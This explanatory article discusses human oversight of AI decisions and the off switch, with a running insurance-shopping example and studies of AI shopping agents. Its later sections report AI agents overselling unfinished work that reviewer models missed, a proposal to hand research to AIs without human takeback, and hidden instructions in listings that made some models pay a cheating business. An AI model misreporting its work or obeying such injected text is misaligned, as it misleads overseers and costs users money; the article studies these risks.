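# Human Oversight of AI Decisions and Shutdown as a Safeguard

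## What checking an AI's decision and switching it off involve

Human oversight means that someone monitors an AI system in use and can correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers, companies and researchers propose it as a safeguard wherever software prepares or makes decisions that matter to people. It covers both checking what the system proposes and being able to switch the system off.

A tenant buying household insurance with an AI assistant is a small example of both checking an AI's decision and switching it off. She asks the assistant to find her a policy, mentions an expensive bicycle and says that she could not pay more than £200 of any claim herself. The assistant compares several hundred policies, shows her three and recommends one. All the policies she could have bought are the *option set*, and the three she sees are the *shortlist*. She is the *overseer*, the person who checks the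 output and may intervene. Rejecting or changing the recommendation is an *override*. *Decision quality* is how well the chosen policy meets her own aims compared with the other available policies.

She can open the recommended policy, find the bicycle clause and the excess, and know within ten minutes whether the policy is acceptable. It is much harder to tell whether it is the best one, because any better policy is probably among the hundreds she was never shown, and she would have to redo the search to find it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that filtered options can steer a choice even when a person formally makes it. The same document quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), on operators who supervise automated control systems.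 Designers installed the computer in these systems because it did the job better than the operator. Bainbridge argued that the operator cannot follow the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable".

*Shutdown* means stopping an AI system or cutting off access to it. The tenant may cancel her subscription, the provider may withdraw the assistant, or a government may order it off the market. In the first year she would hardly mind, because the *fallback*, meaning whatever takes over after a shutdown, would be a comparison website, a broker or an evening with the policy documents. But suppose she lets the assistant renew and switch all her contracts for ten years. By then she no longer knows what a normal premium is or which exclusions to look for. This is *deskilling*, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it.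 Her broker has also retired. The *stopping cost* is what she would lose if the assistant stopped. The switch still works as it did in the first year, but she is now in a state of *dependence*, meaning that the stopping cost is too high for her to accept.

### Before, during and after a decision

A person can approve a decision before it takes effect, watch the system at work and interrupt it, or audit its decisions afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes approval as a gate and live monitoring as a switch. With a gate, the process cannot finish until the person approves it, as when an AI assistant fills in a tenant's insurance application but she must press "buy" herself. With a switch, the process finishes unless someone steps in, as when the assistant says it will renew the policy on Friday unless she objects.

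An older scale of automation levels puts these two arrangements one step apart, at level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) and level 6 (the human has a limited time to veto), but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. The difference is clear when the overseer does nothing. If the tenant is on holiday and reads no messages, she ends up with no policy under the gate, but with whatever policy the assistant picked under the switch. Which of these is safer depends on whether a lapse in cover is worse than poor cover, so a gate is not automatically the more cautious design.

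A gate does not guarantee scrutiny either. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become, because their distinction concerns cause and effect, and no decision is made without the sign-off. An official who approves four hundred cases a day without reading them is still a necessary part of the process.

An audit comes too late for the decision under review. If the tenant finds in her yearly check that the assistant keeps choosing policies that exclude bicycles left in shared hallways, she can change her instructions, but the bicycle stolen in March remains uninsured. Organisations that make many decisions often audit only a sample. The EDPS points out that harm may already have happened by the time of an audit, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. A slow review is not an audit if decisions wait in a batch until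 a reviewer releases them, because it still comes before they take effect.

People can act even earlier, by setting limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking. It happens too fast for a driver to correct, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The tenant sets such a limit when she forbids the assistant to spend more than a certain sum. She then judges a rule, and may never see the individual decisions made under it.

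### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person placed at the right point in the process may still be unable to oversee it effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked what else is needed, and much later work, including the EDPS document, builds on their answer. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, each of which is necessary for reliably averting a risk. She must have an available action that would avert the risk (causal power), know of the danger and the remedy (epistemic access), be able to go through with the action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

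*Causal power* is the ability to change the relevant part of the system or its effects. Overseeing a factory robot may require a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider. An overseer has no causal power if the stop button is broken or if nobody acts on what they say. The EDPS describes an intermediate case. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

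*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. The tenant meets this condition if she is trying to avoid a policy that leaves her bicycle uncovered, but probably not if she is trying to get the best policy on the market.

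*Self-control* is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which so little happens that a normal person cannot help losing focus. Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, who was supposed to monitor the car, had been watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, the American accident investigators faulted both her distraction and Uber's design, which did too little to keep her engaged.

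*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved. Overseers can fail this condition through malice, but conflicting duties are probably a more common cause. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without checking them properly because their targets were based on the number of notices, not their accuracy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes from the four conditions that an employer cannot instil good intentions, but that a job people find stimulating and meaningful makes both attention and willingness more likely.

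The conditions work well for diagnosing a failure but are less useful for deciding beforehand whether an arrangement will be adequate. They depend mostly on the words "sufficient" and "fitting", and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. They say this vagueness is deliberate, because a factory and an admissions office need different things. In their view, the first three conditions together also amount to moral responsibility. It follows that an organisation cannot fairly blame an employee for what she misses if it gives her the title of overseer without the power, knowledge or attention the job needs.

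Sterz and colleagues distinguish fake options from real but unattractive ones, such as halting an entire production line for no reason. By that standard, a person who could stop a system only at ruinous expense still has causal power. That seems right as a definition, but it means we can't tell from the four conditions alone whether anyone is ever likely to shut the system down.

### Oversight measured by harm

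The cost of intervening gets a place of its own in Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks of its use sufficiently. They assess its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. Where the 2024 account looks at the overseer's situation, this definition looks at results. (Kevin Baum is an author of both papers, and of the one on gates and switches, so their agreement on the basic concepts is not independent confirmation.)

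Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* requires the person to notice a wrong output while the system keeps running normally. *Synergy* requires the person to reject bad outputs and keep good ones, ideally so well that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

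Synergy is so much harder because even an overseer who catches most bad decisions can wrongly reject a larger number of good ones. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they justify stepping in. Her *detection rate* is the share of bad decisions that she notices, and her *false alarm rate* is the share of good decisions that she mistakes for bad. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad, and the overseer has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. She catches 40 bad recommendations but also rejects 95 of the 950 good ones, so about seven in ten of her overrides are mistakes. Whether she is a net benefit depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless override. The 40 catches may justify the needless overrides in a hospital, but may well not for the tenant's insurance.

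Gaube and colleagues say that good monitoring requires information to reach the overseer in time, and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. Each of these can fail separately. One threat to correct interpretation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own evidence or judgement should have led to rejecting it. For intervention, they list the overseer's capability (authority, skill and willingness) and the feasibility of intervening, which includes the effort, delay and economic or reputational loss involved. They add that how people perceive these burdens also shapes how they interpret warning signs. If so, heavy burdens both deter people from stopping a system and make them less inclined to conclude that anything is wrong.

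The framework covers more than the person who checks individual outputs. A radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report provides real-time oversight. A developer who tracks the same tool's error rate over months and retrains it provides systemic oversight, and a compliance officer enforces the regulations and contracts that apply to it. This division is useful because some faults can't be seen in any single case. A tenant who sees only the three policies shortlisted for her can't tell that an assistant favours one insurer, though someone with ten thousand shortlists could.

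Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. It exposed weak points, such as two overseers in the hiring case who might each leave the responsibility to the other. These trials tested whether the template helps people think, not whether it reduces harm. Harm is also an incomplete measure of a decision's quality. A mediocre insurance policy may do no harm that anybody would record, but choosing it is still a poor decision if a much better one was available. The EDPS comes closer to addressing this concern when it reserves the word "meaningful" for oversight that improves the quality of decisions. Gaube and colleagues also point out that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, which no template can prevent.

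### Early remarks on the off switch

The idea of cutting a machine's power is almost as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) gives an estimate of perhaps 90,000 listeners for a typical Third Programme broadcast.

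The remark comes near the end of the talk, where Turing discusses what he considered irrational objections to thinking machines. He suggests that people dislike the idea because such a machine might think better than they do. Even if they could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing grants the switch only for the sake of argument, to say that the humiliation would remain, though out of context the remark can be mistaken for a safety proposal. He does not discuss how anyone would recognise a strategic moment.

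Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, pressed this point nine years later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people might always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but they might do so long after the machine had finished, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before he can stop. He also pointed out that the power to stop a machine is of little use without the information needed to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. If a machine takes in data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the terms that Sterz and colleagues introduced more than sixty years later, people in this situation have causal power without epistemic access.

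People can fail to stop a machine in time even when it works slowly enough for them to follow, as another of Wiener's examples shows. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had been watching the wrong thing, or nothing at all. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere effectively once a machine is running, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

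The factory owner would gladly have stopped production had he known in time. The sorcerer's apprentice in the fable Wiener retells would gladly have stopped the enchanted broom fetching water, but he doesn't know how and nearly drowns. Neither of them needed the machine to keep running, but people who use AI at work or at home often do. Any arrangement that relies on a human check and an off switch therefore raises three questions. Can the person check the recommended option, the shortlist, or the whole set of options it came from? What skill does checking take, and does the person still have it after working with the system for a while? What would the people who rely on the system lose if it were stopped, given the fallback they have?

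## The proposal that AI should only advise and people should choose

An assistant that shows the tenant three policies and waits for her to pick one is a simple example of what Holden Karnofsky (2012) called *tool AI*. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recommended this design even for very powerful AI. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. One of his complaints was that the institute seemed to assume such an AI would act on its own.

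In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool shows a person what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings, look at another route or ignore it. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could work this way, because programmers can separate scoring the options from acting on the scores.

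He also saw little reason to fear that a tool would deceive its user. It might misinterpret a request and rank the wrong option first, but neither of its two steps is an instruction to bring about P, so nothing in the program favours misleading the user.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had argued over the idea by email a year earlier. Karnofsky described the tool in a few lines of code that predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome against the user's request, and report the best action. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, pointed out that anyone could turn this into an agent by adding a loop that carries out whatever the tool reports. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true, and granted that the tool would be "enormously dangerous" even without the loop, since it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. By his account, then, tool AI guards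 against a system that acts against its user, but it doesn't stop a user with bad aims from doing harm with it.

### Replies to Karnofsky

According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that tool AI would be hard to build and was not the obvious way to develop AI. Karnofsky's code goes through every possible action, which no program can do for a large problem. Even route planners don't examine every route, and some of the faster methods guarantee only that the route they find is at most a certain percentage, say 10%, longer than the shortest one. For harder problems, there is often no such guarantee, and the answer then depends partly on which options the search method finds easily.

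Explaining the answer is difficult too. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. If a player asks why she should move her pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences, and any version short enough to read leaves out nearly all of it. The designers could tell the program to prefer plans that people find understandable or satisfying, but it would then search for whatever produces that reaction, and a misleading description may produce it more reliably than an accurate one.

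Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, thought that the system's summary of a plan was "nearly the entirety of the problem". A plan to cure a disease would be a long series of steps, such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and writing to a certain politician. A person could judge it only through a description of where the steps lead, written by the same system the person is supposed to be checking. People can't improve the descriptions by comparing several and picking the best, because they don't know what is being described. Training on small problems and spot-checking the results would help, but Armstrong gave these little weight as a security measure. Good options might also be missing from the list the system offers.

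He also argued that most plans go better if a very capable AI supervises them, so a tool that scores plans purely by their results will tend to favour plans that bring people back to it for more advice. People could therefore become more dependent on the tool without any designer intending it, which is relevant to the off switch.

Armstrong assumed a superintelligent system whose plans might affect the whole future of humanity. His objection is weaker where people can easily check the AI's summary against its source. If the assistant tells the tenant that a policy covers her bicycle, she can read the clause in the insurer's own document, which the assistant didn't write. An official who reads a two-page AI summary of a 4,000-page planning file is closer to the situation Armstrong had in mind.

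Another objection is that people won't be content with tools. The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom the 2023 review also quotes, argued that systems limited to advising people would be less efficient and less economically valuable than autonomous ones. Yudkowsky noted that a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and that trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. The critics were largely right, since many people now run AI as agents, partly to avoid waiting for human decisions.

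### Where a limited tool is enough

Much of the argument against Karnofsky concerned a system of almost unlimited ability, and several commenters on Armstrong's post thought that his argument therefore did not address Karnofsky's proposal. They took Karnofsky to mean transparent, much less powerful tools. One commenter gave the example of a spam filter. Nobody can say what each of its thousands of numerical settings means, but engineers know why the method works and what to adjust when it fails. Another replied that this was an unusually favourable case, because most of the more accurate methods are harder to understand.

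Both comments seem right. A comparison website that removes policies with an excess above £200 and sorts the rest by price is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and a good one. The tenant can understand the rule, change it and run it again, and if a policy is missing she can find out why. She needs to check the rule only once. A large language model assistant that reads the policy documents and forms an overall impression of each may well give better advice, but it has no short rule for her to inspect. Karnofsky's proposal is strongest for the many tasks where a sortable list would do, and gives less protection where people want AI because no simple rule captures what they are looking for.

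### What the person can't see in a shortlist

Even if the tenant judges the three policies on her screen fairly, she learns nothing about the ones the assistant left out, which might include every policy from an insurer that pays it no commission. (Experiments are needed to find out how real shopping assistants choose among offers.) The omission would hardly matter if the market had only five policies, because she could read them all, but reading 500 at ten minutes each would take her 83 hours.

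For some problems, a large number of options is no obstacle because the answer is easy to check, however long it took to find. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a mathematical result. But it is often easy to check that an answer is valid and hard to check that it is the best. A driver can confirm that a route reaches Albany without knowing whether a shorter one exists. In some well-understood problems, such as finding the cheapest way to ship goods between warehouses, a program can supply a proof that no cheaper plan is possible, and a person or a second program can check the proof without repeating the search. Nobody has such a proof for the best insurance policy, let alone the best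 job applicant.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call tasks without clear criteria *fuzzy*. Some of these are still easy to supervise. For example, people immediately recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of research implies. Judging an option properly on these tasks may take as much work as producing it, so an overseer who is short of time will have to rely on how convincing it looks.

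### Why the top-scored option disappoints

A search over many options also makes the winner look better than it is, even if the system is honest and its scores are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and showed that it appears whenever someone estimates the value of several options with some error and then picks the highest estimate. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error raised its estimate.

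In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

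Suppose the tenant's policies differ in value, as real options do, and their true values follow a standard normal distribution. An average policy is then worth 0, and a policy worth 1 is better than about 84% of the others. The assistant's score for each policy is its true value plus an independent error, also standard normal. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the top score averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Because true value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, half of a high score is error on average, and the top-scored policy's true value averages about 1.1.

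| Policies searched | Average score of the top-scored policy | Its average true value | Average true value of the best policy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Going from 10 policies to 1,000 doubles both the overstatement, from 1.1 to 2.3, and the value of what the tenant gets. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer forms too rosy a view of the results but doesn't make bad decisions. The tenant should still take the policy with the highest score if scores are all she has. But she would be wrong to rely on the number, for example by cancelling a decent policy and paying an exit fee because the new one scored 4.6.

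The curse shrinks as the options differ more, so the tenant needs to worry least when one policy is far better than the rest. The figures in the 2006 paper understated the curse because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found it. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22). If the options are three times as far apart, this finds the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

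The table also shows that the gap between the policy the tenant gets and the best one available widens from about 0.4 to about 0.9 as the search grows. With 1,000 policies, the best one typically ranks about eleventh by score, because errors in the scores happen to raise several good policies above it. A shortlist of three includes the best policy only about one time in four, even though no one has deceived the tenant and the assistant has done its job reasonably well.

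Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as uncertain evidence and combining it with prior knowledge of such options. In this example, this halves every score. The corrected scores are right on average, but the order stays the same because the typical error was the same for every policy. The order can change when the assistant knows some policies better than others. Suppose an established policy scores 3 with a typical error of 0.5, and a new one scores 4 with a typical error of 1.5. The correction multiplies the first score by 0.8, giving 2.4, and the second by about 0.31, giving 1.2, so the established policy ranks first.

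To make this correction, someone must know how large the errors are and how much policies really vary. An overseer is right to ask an assistant how sure it is of each score, but she then relies on the same system for the answer. The correction also does not remove a bias that all the scores share, or one that favours a particular insurer.

### Sampling the options that nobody showed

A policy worth 2.3 is better than about 99% of all policies, so in a market of 1,000, about ten would be better than the assistant's recommendation. The tenant could look for them by drawing at random from the policies she was not shown and comparing each with the recommendation.

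If 1% of the unshown policies are better, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. (These figures assume a market much larger than the sample. If there are exactly 1,000 policies, ten of them better, the chances are about 40% and 97%.) So if the tenant looks through 50 policies and finds nothing better, she has learned rather little. If she looks through 300 and finds nothing better, she can be fairly confident that less than 1% are better, though not that none are. To be as confident that less than one in a thousand are better, she would need a sample of about 3,000.

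The calculation assumes that the sample is random and drawn from the whole market. If the assistant picks the sample itself, or draws it from a list that already lacks some insurers, the audit can miss the same policies that the shortlist missed. The tenant needs a list from another source, such as a regulator's register.

The other assumption is that she can recognise a better policy when she reads it. If she notices only half of the better ones, a sample of 300 gives her a 78% chance of finding one, not 95%. She will also mistake some worse policies for better ones. If she misjudges 5% of the worse policies this way, she will wrongly prefer about 15 of the 300 to the recommendation, when only about three are really better. Someone who can't tell good policies from bad may therefore end the audit with a worse policy than the assistant's.

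At ten minutes per policy, 300 policies take 50 hours. No tenant would do this for one purchase, but a consumer organisation might do it once for an assistant with a million users, and a hospital or employment office could do it every year. The audit makes most sense as a test of the system, with results that serve all its users.

### Cheaper checks

Before she sees any results, the tenant can take a few minutes to write down what she wants: cover for a bicycle in a shared hallway, an excess of at most £200, and a maximum price. She can then compare the shortlist with her list, so that she doesn't decide bicycle cover was never very important just because three attractive policies lack it. But people often find out what they want by looking at what is available, so she can revise her list as long as she notices that she is doing it.

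AI reviewers also benefit from knowing what to look for. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that AI agents often oversold unfinished work on large tasks that were hard to check. A second copy of the AI, asked to review the work critically, gave a reasonable picture in straightforward cases. It was much more likely to miss cheating if its instructions didn't specify the kind of cheating to look for. Even with such instructions, a persuasive write-up by the first AI sometimes misled it. These are one researcher's observations, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. The author expected this exact behaviour to become much rarer within a year, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks hardest to check.

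A second search by a different system can find options that the first one missed, and its scores can reveal that the first system overrated its top choice. This helps only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes. In the example of 1,000 policies, the top-scored policy has a score of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. If a second assistant's errors are independent of the first's, it will give this policy 2.3 on average, and the tenant will see that the two scores disagree. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second score will average about 4.1, which will seem to confirm the first. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may agree more than people would because they share training data, training methods and sometimes the underlying model. A human broker may be less capable than either assistant and still provide a better second opinion, because her mistakes are different.

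She can also ask which rejected option was strongest and why the assistant rejected it. Karnofsky's definition of a tool includes something similar, since the tool reports other actions that would score well. If the runner-up costs £4 more a month and covers bicycles in hallways, the tenant learns that the assistant put price first. But the assistant chooses the runner-up using the same scores, so it won't mention a policy that it badly underrated. She would learn more by finding a rival policy elsewhere, perhaps through a friend or a broker, and asking the assistant why it ranked that one lower.

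### Deferring when nobody can check

Each of these checks needs someone who can recognise a good option within a reasonable time. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers what to do when no one can. The paper's main examples are open-ended research and high-level strategy for managing the risks of AI itself. Checking such work may be hardly any easier than doing it. If AI systems complete a project that would have taken people several years, reviewers may need years, or at least many months, to assess it.

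An objection to this proposal is that people will find it increasingly difficult not to defer to AI. Thousands of copies of an AI might work in parallel, each perhaps 50 times as fast as a person, and an organisation that insisted on reviewing everything would fall far behind one that did not. At first, people could keep making the strategic decisions while relying on AI for research they can't fully check. But Redwood Research expects human work to become too slow even for that. It recommends preparing for a handover to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because it thinks less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be secretly working against people.

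Under this plan, people test the system beforehand instead of checking each decision. They could choose a field that human experts understand well, such as string theory, keep the known results out of the AI's training data, and see how well it progresses from an early stage. They could ask it to reproduce unpublished research. Or they could train several versions under weaker and stronger supervision and measure how much the behaviour depends on supervision, to estimate how the AI would behave on tasks that no one can supervise.

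All of this assumes that what works on tasks people can check will also work on tasks they can't. Redwood Research acknowledges this, and sets aside the possibility that the AI is deliberately deceiving its testers as a problem that others must solve first. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the assumption is safe even with an honest system. Training an AI on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so its work may look better while the remaining errors get harder to find. In most sciences later experiments would eventually expose these errors, but if the error is concluding that a dangerous AI is safe to release, they may expose it too late.

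Redwood Research calls the risks of a hurried handover huge and would much prefer more time. It wants the AIs to accept shutdown through an official channel and to keep reassessing whether people should take the work back. But it describes one situation in which people should not take the work back, even if things are going badly. In this situation, people have only a few months and no way to slow down, and the AIs are already better than people at making the arrangement safe. Redwood argues that letting the AIs try to repair the arrangement would then work better than halting it.

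## Shopping agents that choose among many offers

An assistant that compares hundreds of insurance policies takes over a job that many people dislike or put off. The best-known study of this reluctance is *When Choice Is Demotivating*, by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 kinds of jam in a grocery shop. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought jam, against 30% at the smaller one. Psychologists call this *choice overload*. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, by Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), lists later experiments that found it with chocolates, pens and pension plans.

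Other experiments found no overload, or found that more options helped. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015), a meta-analysis of 99 observations, looked for the source of those differences and found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult (for instance because time is short), people don't know what they want, or they want to decide with little effort.

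The two meta-analyses are compatible. A shopper who wants blackcurrant jam benefits from a larger selection because it is more likely to include blackcurrant, while a shopper with no favourite just has more jars to compare. If the experiments include both kinds of shopper, the effects can cancel out in the average. The tenant choosing household insurance is more like the shopper with no favourite, since policies differ in dozens of clauses and she may not know which ones matter to her.

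How many options are too many probably also depends on the product. Madadi Asl and colleagues asked 240 students to rate between 4 and 24 mugs and found that satisfaction first rose and then fell as the number of mugs increased. But no student bought a mug, and the study measured satisfaction by how strongly students agreed that they would have bought their top choice. Satisfaction also differs from decision quality, because a satisfied shopper may have missed a better mug.

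An AI agent doesn't get tired of reading offers, but it also doesn't hesitate as people do when there are too many. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, tested language models that simulate customers. As the choice became more overwhelming, existing simulators accepted recommendations at the same or a higher rate, whereas people would more often have put off the decision. An overwhelmed person who leaves a shop empty-handed knows that she has bought nothing, but if a shopping agent has the equivalent problem, it may buy something anyway.

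### A simulated market for restaurant meals

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more options help AI agents. The researchers built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. They ran the largest version, with 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, once with Mexican restaurants and once with building contractors.

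A typical customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent writes a search query, gets back a list of restaurant names and descriptions, and decides which ones to contact. Each restaurant's agent has information about that restaurant's menu, prices and amenities. The restaurants' agents answer questions and send proposals, and the customer's agent pays for one of the proposals, with no person checking any of these steps.

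The researchers measured each customer's *utility* as V × F − P. V is the value to the customer of having her request met, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the dishes she wants, so if these cost $11 on average, V is $22. If her agent pays $9 at a suitable restaurant, her utility is $13. If the restaurant lacks the live music she asked for, F is 0 and her utility is −$9. *Consumer welfare* is the sum of these utilities over all completed orders.

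When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the agents built on the larger commercial models did worse but still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored amenities.

When the researchers then increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, welfare fell for almost every model. GPT-4o lost the least, at 4.3%. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 44%, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 65.4%. Microsoft reports that Sonnet 4's total welfare fell from 1,800 units to 600. This is worse than the optimizer's curse, under which a longer search still tends to find a better option.

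Most of the agents contacted only a few restaurants, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists led agents to talk to unsuitable restaurants, whose proposals then arrived early. The agents strongly favoured early proposals and almost never chose the third one they received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

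A person phoning restaurants one by one may sensibly take the first acceptable table, because each further call takes time, but an agent can compare three proposals in seconds. If customers' agents all take the first acceptable offer, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less.

### Position, badges and wording

The order of offers also matters in an ordinary web shop. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed an agent eight products of the same kind, such as toothpastes. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached badges at random. A badge was as likely to appear on a bad product as on a good one, so they could separate its effect on sales from that of product quality.

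The table shows how often each agent would pick a product that it otherwise picked 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position had an effect of similar size. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose one product when that product was moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row. For Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset only a 17% increase. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect, but telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge.

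Sellers can use the wording of a listing in the same way. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three quarters of the cases the rewrite made no statistically significant difference, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

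Bansal and colleagues tried cruder methods in their restaurant market, such as fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to choose a particular restaurant. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the cheating business.

Position seems to matter less when one offer is clearly better. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested models on headphone offers that differed only in price and position. For price-sensitive models, a favourable position was worth at most 3.2% of the price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two small models that hardly responded to price.

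### Results with newer models

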